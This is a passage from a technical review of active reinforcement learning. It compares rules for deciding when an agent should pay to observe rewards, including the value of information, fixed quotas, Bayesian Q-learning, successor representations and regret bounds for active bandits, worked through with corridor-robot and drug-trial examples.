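In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) tested a related rule, which favours frequently visited states, on fixed collections of recorded moves where the learner could see the rewards in only a limited number of states. In an environment with two rooms connected by a narrow passage, and with rewards visible in 30% of the states, this rule led to an average return of 0.1. Choosing states at random gave 0.5, and the best possible choice gave 1.0. They explain that the frequency rule overlooks the few states connecting the rooms. In another environment,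 where the recorded behaviour mostly passed through useful states, the rule did better than random choice. Their learner replaces missing rewards with zero, which an agent with a proper belief about them would not do, so the size of the effect may not carry over to such an agent.

A more refined rule counts only the best policy's visits. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, prove an upper limit on how much worse a learned policy can be than the best policy. Part of this limit depends on the recorded transitions, which no new label can change, and the rest depends on the uncertainty about rewards, averaged over the best policy's moves. Ideally, then, new labels would reduce uncertainty wherever the best policy goes. The learner doesn't know the best policy, so the algorithm looks for uncertain rewards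 in states from which the learner can reach the states it currently values most.

For a Late Fork where each move has a separate reward, the ideal target gives the forced moves at least as much weight as the better turn and gives the worse turn none. The limit is still correct, but it stays high when the agent is unsure about the forced moves, even if it already knows which way to turn. The difference in visits between policies is a better guide here because it gives the forced moves zero weight.

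### When an unavoidable step is worth a query

Rewards at unavoidable steps cancel when an agent compares policies, but querying one can still be useful if the answer is evidence about rewards elsewhere. Krueger and colleagues note that an agent can exploit such statistical links by querying the rewards that are most informative about others.

Suppose the robot believes that the first move of the corridor earns a point with the same unknown probability as the right turn, perhaps because both cross the same kind of tile. One query on the first move then shifts its estimate for the right turn from 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.25, just as a query on the right turn would. Querying the first move is slightly better, because the robot gets the answer before it turns, so it can use the answer on the same walk and doesn't have to risk a bad turn to get it. With a query cost of 0.5, this query is worthwhile with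 four later walks, while a query at the fork needs five.

Links like this are common in larger problems, where agents usually predict rewards from features that many states share. Zhang and colleagues fit such a reward model, so each label reduces the uncertainty about every move with similar features. An agent that uses this kind of model should not rule out a query about a move just because the move is unavoidable. It has to check whether the answer would change its predictions for any move that some policies make more often than others.

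### The cost of getting there

In active reinforcement learning, an agent has to make a move before it can query the reward for it, so even a relevant reward may not be worth seeing. Suppose the corridor has a side passage that the robot enters on only one in ten attempts, and each attempt earns 2 points less than its best known policy. The robot will lose an average of 20 points to see the reward inside once, and the query subtracts another 0.5. Seeing the reward is worthwhile only if the answer gains the robot more than 20.5 points over the remaining walks.

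Testing an option lost no expected reward in the Late Fork example or the drug trial, because the two options looked equally good. If the left turn earned 0.6 points on average, each test of the right turn would lose an expected 0.1 points in addition to the query cost.

Sometimes the agent must also go somewhere to make a reward visible, such as an area with sensors. Kazemipour and colleagues use a model of when rewards are visible to plan which ones to observe and where to go to see them. Their algorithm assumes that any reward it has never seen is as low as possible, so that the agent does not keep seeking rewards that can never be observed. This caution could also keep the agent away from rewards that are merely hard to see, so Kazemipour and colleagues alternate this planner with a second one that sends the agent to try to observe unseen rewards.

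### Algorithms that estimate the value of a query

Krueger and colleagues built several query rules on posterior sampling. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one possible world at random from its belief, works out the best policy for that world and follows it until the episode ends. An action with an uncertain reward looks excellent in some of the sampled worlds, so the agent sometimes tries it. Osband and Van Roy (2016) argue in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* that posterior sampling learns more efficiently than existing methods that plan for the most favourable world consistent with the evidence. It also has to solve only one fully specified world per episode.

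Posterior sampling gives the agent a way to choose actions but no reason to query, because every reward in the sampled world is already fixed. The simplest addition is a fixed-quota rule, under which the agent queries each move on its first few visits, but the agent then has to choose the quota.

In Krueger and colleagues' simulated query rollouts, the agent chooses a query quota by simulation. It takes a short list of possible quotas, samples worlds from its belief, and simulates its own learning under each quota across all the episodes. It then picks the quota with the highest average return after query costs. A faster version assumes that the agent can learn the queried rewards without visiting the states first. This version is fast enough to run before every episode, so the agent can lower the quota as time runs out, but it ignores the cost of getting to a state. Both versions apply the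 same quota to every move, so on a Late Fork they would still incur query costs for the forced moves.

To treat moves differently, Krueger and colleagues estimate a separate value of information for each reward. They imagine two agents, one that knows R(s, a) and one that doesn't, and compare the policies that each would choose:

VOI = E[V(π_informed) − V(π_ignorant)]

Here V is the expected return of a policy in a world sampled from the agent's belief, and the average is over such worlds. There are two versions:

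- The greedy estimate compares the agent as it is now with the same agent after it has learned R(s, a).
- The omniscient estimate compares an agent that knows every reward except R(s, a) with one that knows them all.

If the rewards are independent of one another, both estimates are zero for an unavoidable step, because the two imagined agents choose the same policy. The estimates can differ for other steps. Suppose an agent knows that the left route of an Early Fork earns 1.6 points and that each of two moves on the right route is equally likely to earn 0 or 1. Learning that one of these moves earns 1 raises the right route's expected total to 1.5, which is still too low to change the choice, so the greedy estimate is 0 for both moves. But an agent that already knows one move earns 1 would benefit from learning about the other, so the omniscient estimate is 0.1 points per episode for each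 move.

The greedy estimate leaves out the value of learning both rewards. The omniscient estimate includes it but counts it twice, once for each reward, even though learning both is worth only 0.1 in total. When two rewards are substitutes, the omniscient estimate can instead be too low, because it assumes the agent already has the other answer.

The agent then turns either estimate into a quota for each move:

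N(s, a) = k × E × VOI / c

E is the number of episodes remaining, c is the query cost, and k is an adjustable setting for how readily the agent asks. The quota is zero for unavoidable steps and falls as fewer episodes remain.

The weakness of this formula is that it uses the value of perfect information, although each query reveals only one noisy reward. In the earlier Late Fork example, with 20 walks remaining, c = 0.5 and k = 1, the quota is 6.4 queries, which would cost 3.2 points. Perfect information about the right turn is worth the same amount, so an agent that used the whole quota could at best break even. The first query gains 2.5 of those points, and five more would cost 2.5 but could add at most 0.7. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they used perfect information and planned to try the value of actual samples next. They also note that the formula ignores the cost of reaching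 a state.

### How the algorithms performed

Krueger and colleagues compared these rules in three small environments:

- A chain of length 10 with a reward only at the end.
- A "long-Y", also of length 10, in which a long series of unavoidable states leads to a fork. Ideally, the agent should query only the two states at the ends of the branches.
- A 4 × 4 grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal and 0 everywhere else.

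Each run lasted 4,096 episodes, with a query cost of either 1 or 10. The agents knew the transitions and the number of episodes, and had to learn only the average rewards. For comparison, one simple rule allowed up to 25 queries per move, and another allowed the same total number of queries but set no limit per move. Krueger and colleagues had tuned the limit of 25 by hand in earlier experiments, which they note would not usually be possible in a real application.

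On the long-Y, the rules based on the value of information performed best because they did not query the unavoidable states. On the chain, the faster version of simulated query rollouts did better, and the results on the grid were similar. The value-based rules earned more reward on the chain, but they spent so much on queries that they scored lower overall.

Krueger and colleagues had set k to 1, which led to too many queries, probably because the starting quotas were so high. The agents began with a normally distributed belief about each reward, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a choice between two such rewards, perfect information about one of them is worth about 0.4 points per episode. With 4,096 episodes ahead, the formula gives a starting quota for each reward of about 1,600 queries at a query cost of 1, and about 160 at a query cost of 10. The agents updated their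 quotas before every episode, so the quotas would shrink as the agents became surer which option was better, but both started far above the hand-tuned 25. The researchers suggest that a smaller k might have helped.

The value-based rules also made relatively few of their queries in the early episodes, when an answer would have been useful for longest. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut: each estimate used a single sampled world, and in many such worlds knowing a particular reward makes no difference, even if knowing it is valuable on average. An unavoidable step still gets a value of exactly zero from one sample, which is the result that helps most on the long-Y, so the shortcut mainly adds noise at the states worth querying. Krueger and colleagues report that using more samples can improve performance significantly.

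On the chain with the higher query cost, an agent that never queried did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues think this was probably because the task was hard and the agents' initial beliefs were too optimistic. Under a standard normal belief, a reward of 1 or more is fairly likely for any move, but only the end of the chain gave a reward. An agent with this belief may well incur query costs looking for rewards that do not exist.

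They describe the work as preliminary and warn that the results are not a rigorous test of the algorithms' strength. They think the experiments show that it helps to treat moves differently and to revise the query strategy over time. The long-Y is good evidence that treating moves differently helps, although they designed it to have many unavoidable states, and the agents knew from the start which ones they were.

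## Why do model-free learners ask questions that cannot change their decisions?

On the long-Y, the value-based agents didn't ask about the forced moves because they could tell that both of the policies they imagined would make those moves. A model-free learner can't compare policies this way, and it can go wrong in two ways. If its designer treats a query as one more action with its own Q-value, the learner usually stops asking. If the designer adds a separate rule for when to query, the learner asks about forced moves as readily as about real choices.

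### Why a query looks like a bad action

Suppose the corridor robot learns separate Q-values for each move with and without a query. Both versions lead to the same place and earn the same reward, so if Q* is the correct Q-value, then

Q*(s, a with query) = Q*(s, a without query) − c

With c = 1, the right turn is worth 5 points without a query and 4 with one. Temporal-difference learners, such as Q-learning, correct each estimate using their estimate for the next state. Schulze and Evans conclude that such agents learn to avoid the query for every action.

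The Q-learning rule needs a reward at every step, even when the robot doesn't look. The robot can keep a running estimate of each reward and use it whenever the real one is hidden, as the Q-learners in *Beyond Optimism* do. Suppose the robot turns right, takes the penalty for looking, and sees 5 points. From then on it fills in 5 whenever it turns right without looking. If the Q-values for turning right with and without looking both start at 0 and η is one half, they change as follows.

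| Times the robot has tried each version | Right turn with a query | Right turn without a query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.375 |
| Many | 4 | 5 |

The version without a query is ahead from the first try, and the gap widens until it equals the query cost.

An answer is useful because it makes later estimates more accurate, but the update has no term for that. It contains only the reward, the query cost and the best Q-value of the next state, which is the same state whether or not the robot looked. (If the state included a memory of past answers, asking would change the next state and this argument would not hold.) A correct Q-value is also the expected return if the agent acts well afterwards, and an agent that already knows how to act well doesn't need answers.

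In the corridor this does little harm, because one look at each turn is enough. It does more harm when rewards vary. Suppose the clinic's new drug cures 80% of patients, but the first patient to take it doesn't recover. The learner estimates a cure rate of zero and goes back to the old drug. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an occasional random prescription of the new drug would correct the mistake. Here, such a prescription helps only if the clinic also pays to see the result. Otherwise the learner fills in its own estimate of zero and learns nothing. As Krueger and colleagues point out, an agent facing a single repeated choice should try an option it believes to be worse only if it will query the result.

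The result depends on the learner filling in the missing rewards. If it skips the update when it hasn't looked, the value of the unqueried right turn never changes. With a starting value of 0, the queried turn climbs to 4 and the robot looks on every walk. With a starting value of 10, the unqueried turn stays at 10 and the robot never looks again. In both cases, how often the robot asks depends on the starting value and not on how useful the answer is.

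### Optimism and random exploration don't help

High starting values are a standard way to make a learner explore. Untried actions have high estimates, so the agent tries them, and disappointing rewards then lower the estimates. *Beyond Optimism* shows how this fails when the reward is hidden. In its example, an agent starts near the left end of a row of cells, with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which loses it points. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins, so it takes the nearer one without pushing the button. Since it never sees that coin's value, its estimate stays high and it takes the same coin again.

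Giving this agent a transition model helps only if the agent uses it to work out what an answer would change. With the model alone, it would know exactly how to reach the large coin, but also that pressing the button reduces its reward and that the small coin is closer. Schulze and Evans make the same point about optimism in active reinforcement learning, where an optimistic agent plans as though its hopeful picture of the world were correct and so never queries.

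Random exploration produces some queries. If the robot picks a random action on one step in ten, and half the actions include a query, it will query on 5% of its steps. But that rate is the same at A, B and C, and it falls to zero as the robot phases out random actions.

*Beyond Optimism* tested Q-learners with five standard exploration methods, including optimistic starting values and bonuses for rarely tried actions, on small grids where a large coin was worth 1 point and distracting coins were worth 0.1. In one version, the learners lost 0.2 points each time they asked to see a reward. They did reasonably well when they could see every reward, but when some rewards were hidden, most runs did not end with the best policy. Their early reward estimates were poor, and the resulting Q-values steered them away from actions that would have revealed rewards, so the estimates did not improve.

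### The fixed-quota rule and its waste

The simplest fix is to use Q-learning only to choose moves and use the fixed-quota rule for queries. In Schulze and Evans's version, the learner also stops picking a move for random exploration once it has used up that move's quota, since it would learn nothing more from the move.

This learner does ask questions, but it also asks about forced moves. Suppose a Late Fork has four forced moves followed by a choice between two turns, with a quota of three and c = 0.5. The robot makes 3 × 6 = 18 queries and loses 9 points. Twelve of those queries are about forced moves, so 6 of the 9 points are spent on questions that cannot change its decisions.

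The robot also asks the useless questions first. On every walk it makes all the forced moves but only one of the turns, so on each of its first three walks it asks five questions, and only one of the answers could affect what it does.

A smaller quota would waste fewer points on the forced moves but leave the robot with less evidence about the turns. With a quota of one, the robot wastes only 2 points but has to choose between the turns after seeing each reward once.

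But the waste doesn't grow with the horizon. Suppose the queries lead the robot to a turn that earns half a point more per walk than the one it would otherwise have taken. The robot then recovers the 9 points it lost by querying in 18 later walks, while a robot that queried only the turns would recover its 3 points in six. This difference hardly matters over hundreds of walks, which is one reason the rule is hard to improve on in long runs.

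A single quota also works poorly when some rewards are much noisier than others. Schulze and Evans give the example of two normally distributed rewards with variances of 1 and 1,000. To estimate both averages equally well, the agent would need a thousand times as many observations of the second reward, so a quota large enough for that reward would be far too large for the first. The agent may not need equal accuracy, but that depends on how close the competing policies are, which the quota doesn't account for either.

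### Why the obvious fix fails

An obvious improvement is to skip the query in any state with only one action. To apply this rule, the robot needs to know only how many actions its current state offers, not where they lead. In the Late Fork above, the rule eliminates all 12 useless queries and keeps the 6 useful ones.

In Early Fork the same rule removes queries that the robot needs. Suppose the left route earns 0, 1 and 1 points on its three moves, and the right route earns 1, 0 and 0. The robot has a choice only at the start, so under this rule it queries only the first move of each route and sees 0 on the left and 1 on the right. If it expects the same reward from every other move, it goes right from then on and earns 1 point per walk instead of 2. More queries at the fork would only make it more confident in the wrong route.

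The forced move in Late Fork and the second move of a route in Early Fork look alike if the robot considers only its current state. In both, it has one available action, a hidden reward and a known query cost. Because of how the states connect, every policy makes the forced move in Late Fork, but a policy can avoid the move in Early Fork by choosing differently earlier.

A more refined local test has the same problem. The robot could query only in states where its two best Q-values are close, because a small correction there could change its choice. In Early Fork, this test would correctly identify the fork as a close decision. But four of the six rewards that determine the decision belong to moves in other states, which don't have two Q-values to compare, so the robot would never ask about them.

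### What visit counts can show

Krueger and colleagues suggested that visit counts might help a model-free learner recognise unavoidable steps. The robot can collect these counts without asking questions, because it always sees its own moves. The table shows the counts it would have in the two environments after one walk to the left, and after 20 walks split evenly between left and right.

| Environment | Move | Actions available | Visits after 1 walk | Visits after 20 walks | Can the reward matter? |
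|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fork | Any forced move | 1 | 1 | 20 | No |
| Late Fork | Left turn | 2 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Early Fork | First move on the left route | 2 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Early Fork | Second move on the left route | 1 | 1 | 10 | Yes |

The counts separate the forced moves from the rest after 20 walks, but not after one, when the robot has made every move on its path exactly once. A robot could therefore walk both routes before it asks anything, then skip questions about moves it made on every walk.

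If the robot waits to ask, the answer helps on fewer walks. In the earlier Late Fork example, an answer about the right turn was worth 0.125 points for each later walk, so waiting two walks would lose 0.25 points. Leaving out just one round of queries on the two forced moves would save 1 point, so the robot should wait.

The test works only if the robot has tried the alternatives. Suppose the robot could bypass the second forced move through a side door but has never used that door. The move's count still equals the number of walks, so the robot treats its reward as irrelevant. If the move actually loses 10 points, the robot will keep losing them.

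Chance causes another problem. On the slippery floor, the robot's first move is still unavoidable, but its count won't match the number of walks because some attempts fail. The robot would have to compare the move's average count between walks that ended with a left turn and walks that ended with a right turn, then check whether the difference was noise. This is easy with one fork, but a maze with ten two-way choices has 1,024 policies, and most of them would have no walks to compare.

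### Bayesian Q-learning

A Q-value is a single number, so the learner can't distinguish a well-tested estimate from a guess. *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) replaces this number with a probability distribution. For each action in each state, the learner stores four numbers that describe its belief about the average return and how much the return varies.

The learner then asks what it would gain from knowing one Q-value exactly. Suppose the true value of action a turned out to be q. The gain is:

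- E[Q of the second-best action] − q, if a is currently the best action and q is below that second-best value
- q − E[Q of the best action], if a is not currently the best and q is above that best value
- 0 in every other case

The average of this gain over the learner's belief about q is the value of perfect information, VPI(s, a). The learner picks the action with the highest E[Q(s, a)] + VPI(s, a), so it tries an action that looks worse if that action has a good enough chance of being better than expected. If the left route has a known Q-value of 1.5 and the right route is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, learning about the right route is worth 0.25.

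This is the value of information again, calculated without a transition model. It worked well for exploration. Dearden and colleagues compared total rewards over ten runs in three environments, tuning every method for each environment. In a maze with 264 states and three flags to collect, their best version earned an average of 818 points in the first 20,000 steps, while none of the older methods earned more than 270. By the second 20,000 steps, a simple method that favours actions with high Q-values had almost caught up, with 1,024 points against 1,100. On a short chain of states, another method, which passes exploration bonuses back from one state to another, outperformed all their versions.

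Their learners saw every reward without having to query it. If we use the same formula to choose queries, it fails in the same way as the one-action rule. In a state with only one action, there is no second-best action to switch to, so the gain is zero whatever the true value is. Zero is correct for a forced move in Late Fork but wrong for the second move of a route in Early Fork. At the fork itself, the formula correctly assigns value to knowing the total for the right route, but that total is the sum of three rewards, and the robot has to query them one at a time in states where the formula assigns no value to querying.

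Like Krueger and colleagues' estimates, the formula uses the value of perfect information, which Dearden and colleagues suggest scaling down by a constant. They also can't guarantee that their learner will keep trying every action, because it may never retry an action whose estimated value of information falls too low.

Dearden and colleagues soon applied the idea to model-based learning. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes their 1999 method, which computes distributions over Q-values from a belief about the transitions. The survey's main criticism is that looking one step ahead can give a very limited view of what an action might reveal. In more recent model-free work, *Value of Information-Enhanced Exploration in Bootstrapped DQN* (Plataniotis, Akasiadis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) adds the value of information to a neural-network version of Q-learning that trains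 several sets of Q-values and treats their disagreement as uncertainty.

### Uncertainty without a decision

Some learners query wherever their Q-values are most uncertain, without comparing actions. The learner in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* asks a person for a demonstration when its uncertainty about a Q-value exceeds a threshold that changes during training. This is a sensible way to find unfamiliar situations, but it can also lead a learner to ask about forced moves, where no answer could change its decision.

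Suppose the robot in the Late Fork with four forced moves has the same independent Beta(0.5, 0.5) belief, with a variance of 0.125, about every reward. The Q-value of a turn depends on one unknown reward. The Q-value of the first forced move depends on five, because it includes all the rewards that follow, so its variance is about five times as large. A robot that queried where its Q-values were most uncertain would start at the beginning of the corridor, where asking is pointless, and query the fork last.

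Curiosity bonuses can make this mistake even more persistent. They give a learner extra, artificial reward for observations it failed to predict. Suppose the corridor has a side room with a screen that shows a new coin toss every second. After a thousand tosses the robot still guesses wrong half the time, so the bonus never fades, even though the tosses are irrelevant to the task. *Beyond Optimism* warns that bonuses of this general kind are sensitive to noise and often consider only the immediate step. A bonus for rarely visited states would shrink as the robot returned to the screen, but it would still draw the robot to every forced move and every useless screen a few times, much as a fixed quota would.

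### Asking a teacher

A query to a teacher can reveal which action to take rather than what reward an action earned. Vandenhof's master's thesis, *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a single "ask the teacher" action that is available in every state at a fixed cost. Its algorithm, VOE/Q, uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network stores the Q-values. The algorithm takes the query cost into account and chooses between acting and asking with a rule based on the value of information, so it can ask even when asking doesn't have the highest Q-value.

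Vandenhof tested VOE/Q on a maze and on Freeway, an Atari game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Without the teacher, it did substantially better than many other exploration strategies. With the teacher, it again beat the alternatives and collected more reward than reinforcement learning without help. This is good evidence that a model-free learner can weigh whether a question is worth asking. It is much weaker evidence about unavoidable steps, because a Freeway player can go forward, go back or wait at nearly every moment, and so has few forced moves on which to waste a question.

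A more recent rule bases queries on learning progress instead of the state. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube, with an oracle standing in for a human helper. Their method, SPARQ, tracks a measure of progress such as the return per episode or the distance to the cube. The robot asks for help if progress has worsened by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It can ask only if it has queries left in its budget and a cooldown period has passed since its last query. When it asks, the oracle's action replaces its own.

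They compared this with never asking, asking at random and asking at every step. These were the results after 50,000 training steps with c = 0.05.

| Rule | Success rate | Share of query budget used | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| Ask when progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

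SPARQ was just as successful as constant asking with half as many queries. But random asking matched that success with slightly fewer queries than SPARQ and a slightly higher return. At this low penalty per query, constant asking had the highest return of all.

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H say random asking succeeded because the task is simple. The robot sees only the cube's two coordinates and gets a steady signal of how close it is, so help is about equally useful at almost any moment. They argue that SPARQ spreads its queries more evenly over time, which would tire a human helper less, and that its advantage should be clearer on harder tasks. That may be right, but their single simulated task doesn't test it.

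Even on harder tasks, stalled progress is a sign that the robot needs help, but the rule doesn't identify what it needs help with. If a robot in a Late Fork stalls because it keeps taking the wrong turn, its patience may run out in the middle of a forced stretch, and it will ask there. Progress also stops once the robot has mastered the task. SPARQ keeps making occasional queries after that point, and the SPARQ paper proposes an extra rule to switch them off. An agent in active reinforcement learning couldn't easily use this method either, because it would need to track its returns, which it can see only by making the queries it is trying to limit.

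### Learning to predict visits

A learner can also predict how often it will visit each state, using much the same update that it uses for rewards. Predictions of this kind are called successor representations, and they lie somewhere between model-free and model-based learning. For a chosen move g, the learner in *Beyond Optimism* keeps a table V of expected future visits to g. Leaving out the discount on later visits, its update is

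new V(s, a) = old V(s, a) + η × [hit + best V(s′) − old V(s, a)]

Here "hit" is 1 if the robot has just made move g and 0 otherwise. This is Q-learning with an artificial reward for making move g. The robot always knows which move it has made, so it can update the table at every step without making a query.

To explore, the learner picks the move it has tried least often as its goal and uses the table for that goal to get there. When it isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest Q-value, and it explores less often as it gains experience. Asking to see a reward counts as part of the move, so the learner eventually tries every move with a query, even if its Q-value is low. *Beyond Optimism* proves that this learner keeps returning to every move, provided it can get from any state to any other. In the experiments with coins, it was the only method that found the best policy in the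 great majority of runs across all the environments.

The learner solves the problem of never asking by asking everywhere. It tries all moves as evenly as possible, so in the Late Fork with four forced moves, about two-thirds of its queries would still be useless. In the experiments, it also kept exploring and observing rewards after it had found the best policy.

The same predictions could in principle identify the forced moves. A model-based agent can find an unavoidable step by planning with made-up rewards, which gives the largest and smallest number of times any policy takes that step. Q-learning can learn both numbers from experience, because the made-up rewards are never hidden. In Late Fork, both would approach 1 for a forced move. For the second move of a route in Early Fork, the largest would approach 1 and the smallest 0, so the robot would know that the move's reward might matter.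 The agent in *Beyond Optimism* learns only the largest number, which it uses to navigate.

The learner would need a lot of experience and memory to do this. Like Q-values, the predictions spread backwards gradually over many walks, and they are wrong until the robot has found the alternatives. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10,000 moves. A table of 10,000 predictions for each move would hold 100 million numbers, or 200 million for both the largest and the smallest, compared with 10 million in a full transition table. *Beyond Optimism* acknowledges that its predictions implicitly estimate how the environment works, and suggests replacing the tables with a single neural network in larger problems. By Chen and colleagues' memory-based definition, a learner that kept all these tables would not be model-free.

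## When should an agent stop asking?

In a problem with no states, such as the choice between two drugs, no reward is unavoidable and the agent never has to travel to see one. The main thing left to decide is how long to keep querying. Krueger and colleagues study this case as an active bandit, with K actions to choose from at each of n steps and a query cost of c. They measure performance by regret, which is what the agent loses by not simply choosing the best action at every step without looking:

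regret = sum over all steps of (average reward of the best action − reward received + c if the agent queried)

Suppose the new drug cures 60% of patients and the old one 50%. If a clinic loses 0.5 points for each of the 100 results it requests, and gives 30 patients the old drug before settling on the new one, its expected regret is 50 + 3 = 53 points.

### Query first, then never again

The best strategy is to query for some number of steps and then stop for good. Suppose the clinic decides that the result for patient 200 isn't worth 0.5 points. When patient 201 arrives, the clinic has learned nothing new and has one fewer patient on whom to use a result. The value of a result can only have fallen, and getting one still takes 0.5 points, so the clinic declines again, and does the same for every remaining patient.

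Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) prove in *The Price of Knowledge* that an agent loses nothing by making all its queries first and then repeating a single action without querying, whatever the true rewards are. Given any strategy that mixes queried and unqueried steps, they construct a new one that simulates it and carries out all of its queried steps first, in their original order. The new strategy then picks one of the old strategy's unqueried actions at random and repeats it to the end. On average, this earns as much as the old strategy's unqueried actions did.

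The proof assumes that average rewards don't drift over time and that the agent learns nothing from steps where it doesn't query. The clinic must also know roughly how many patients are coming. If it planned for 1,000 and then learns that another 10,000 are coming, a result it had declined may become worth getting. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) handles an unknown horizon by assuming a short one and doubling it whenever the agent runs past it, so the agent can start asking again.

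The argument also fails when the agent faces more than one state. A robot that declines to query on square A of the corridor may still have good reason to query on square C. Similarly, if each patient arrives with a medical history, the clinic can skip the familiar cases and pay for the result of an unusual one.

### Why one answer looks worthless

An agent that follows this pattern needs a rule for when to stop. Stopping as soon as the next answer is worth less than c fails for the same reason that the clinic with the 80% drug would never start its test.

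Suppose the clinic has tried the new drug on ten patients and seen four cures. Starting from its Beta(0.5, 0.5) belief, it now estimates a cure rate of 4.5/11, or about 0.41, against a known 0.5 for the old drug. One more cure would not change the prescription, and a second would only bring the two drugs level. Longer runs of results have value because they could change the prescription.

| Further results | Chance that the clinic switches | Value per later patient | Value divided by number of results |
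|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9% | 0.0033 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0061 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |

If 10,000 patients are still to come, ten results are worth about 99 points. The queries subtract 5 points, and trying the new drug, which currently looks worse, subtracts about 1 more. A clinic that stopped asking now would therefore give up more than 90 points.

The one-step estimate is called the knowledge gradient. It is the expected rise in the estimated reward of the best-looking action after one more observation, and in effect it assumes that this observation is the last one the agent will learn from. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) analyses a rule that always makes the observation with the highest knowledge gradient. The rule is optimal when only one observation remains, but *Improving the Knowledge Gradient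 Algorithm* (2023) notes that one-step rules are not optimal in general when more remain. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) describes the bandit version as a single step of improvement on a policy that always takes the action that looks best at the start.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces the problem to a 1984 paper by the economists Radner and Stiglitz, which pointed out that information may not have diminishing returns. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) describes the same pattern in laboratory experiments. When an experiment is noisy, the total value of repeating it follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off.

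One remedy is to value observations in batches instead of one at a time. For each action, the agent finds the batch size with the highest value per observation, then tries the action whose best batch has the highest such value. In the clinic's case, the best batch is five results. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, show that because of the S-curve, an agent with many identical options and a limited budget often does better to ignore some of them. An even split may leave too few observations of any option to learn something useful.

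### How many queries are worth making

A rough calculation gives the right number of queries for a long horizon. Suppose the agent makes m queries and then commits to one action. The queries cost cm. An average of m noisy rewards is typically off by about 1/√m, so the agent may commit to an action that is worse than the best by about that much, and it repeats the mistake for roughly n steps. Leaving out constant factors,

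regret ≈ cm + n/√m

The first term grows with m and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative c − n/(2m^(3/2)) to zero gives the best number of queries:

m = (n/2c)^(2/3)

If we put this back into the sum, the regret is about 1.9 × c^(1/3) × n^(2/3).

With n = 10,000 and c = 2, the formula gives 184 queries. These add 368 points of regret and the remaining error adds another 737, for a total of about 1,105. Stopping after 50 queries would raise the total to 1,514, and continuing to 1,000 would raise it to 2,316. With c = 50, the agent should make only about 22 queries, for a total regret of about 3,230. Making c 25 times larger only about triples the regret because the agent asks less.

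In an ordinary bandit, where the agent sees every reward without asking, worst-case regret grows only with the square root of n. The difference comes from pairs of actions that are almost equally good. If their average rewards differ by Δ, telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² observations.

- In an ordinary bandit, each trial of the worse action loses only Δ, so telling them apart loses about 1/Δ in total. Never finding out loses up to nΔ. The two losses are equal when Δ = 1/√n, and both are then √n.
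- In an active bandit, each observation costs c however small the gap is, so telling them apart costs about c/Δ². This equals nΔ when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and both are then c^(1/3) × n^(2/3).

A horizon 100 times longer therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by 10 in an ordinary bandit and by about 22 in an active one. Tucker and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat the active bandit's rate in the worst case. Their proof uses a set of fair coins plus one biased by (c/n)^(1/3). To find the biased coin reliably, an agent has to look at so many tosses that looking reduces its total reward about as much as guessing would.

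This puts active bandits in a harder class of problem than ordinary bandits. Partial monitoring is the general theory of repeated decisions in which the feedback may not include the reward. In this theory, problems with two possible outcomes fall into four classes by how fast the worst-case regret must grow: trivial (no regret), easy (√n), hard (n^(2/3)) and hopeless (n). Krueger and colleagues place ordinary bandits in the easy class and active bandits in the hard one. In a hard problem, the agent sometimes has to take an action it knows is not the best just to learn something, as it does in an active bandit whenever it makes a query.

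The n^(2/3) rate describes the worst case, in which the gap is the size that makes regret largest for the given horizon. When the gaps stay fixed as n grows, Schur and colleagues prove that regret can grow much more slowly, with the logarithm of n. They also allow the query cost to differ between actions. For example, a person can quickly check a short factual answer, but a long mathematical proof needs an expert. Their algorithm C3-GP can query an action with a low query cost to learn about a similar action with a higher one. In simulations, its regret stayed nearly flat as the highest query cost rose, while the regret of the older methods they tested increased.

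### The mind-changing cost heuristic

The rough formula assumes the worst case, so an agent that follows it will often ask too much when one action is clearly better. In principle, the agent could calculate the best decision for every belief it might come to hold. But even with rewards of 0 or 1, the number of possible beliefs grows as n^(2K). For two actions and 10,000 steps, that is on the order of 10^16. Schulze and Evans approximate this calculation with tree search. Krueger and colleagues looked for something cheaper, and proposed the mind-changing cost heuristic (MCCH). The agent queries if

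c × m̂ < α × R̂

The terms are:

- m̂ is an estimate of how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best action to draw level with the best.
- R̂ is the regret the agent expects if it commits to the best-looking action now and never queries again.
- α is an adjustable setting for how readily the agent asks.

To calculate m̂, the agent computes a number for each action other than the one that looks best. It adds 1 to the number of rewards it has seen for that action, multiplies by the gap in estimated reward between that action and the best-looking one, squares the result and doubles it. m̂ is the smallest of these numbers, rounded up, and is never less than 1. The formula probably uses a square because a running count needs about four times as many observations to move twice as far by chance.

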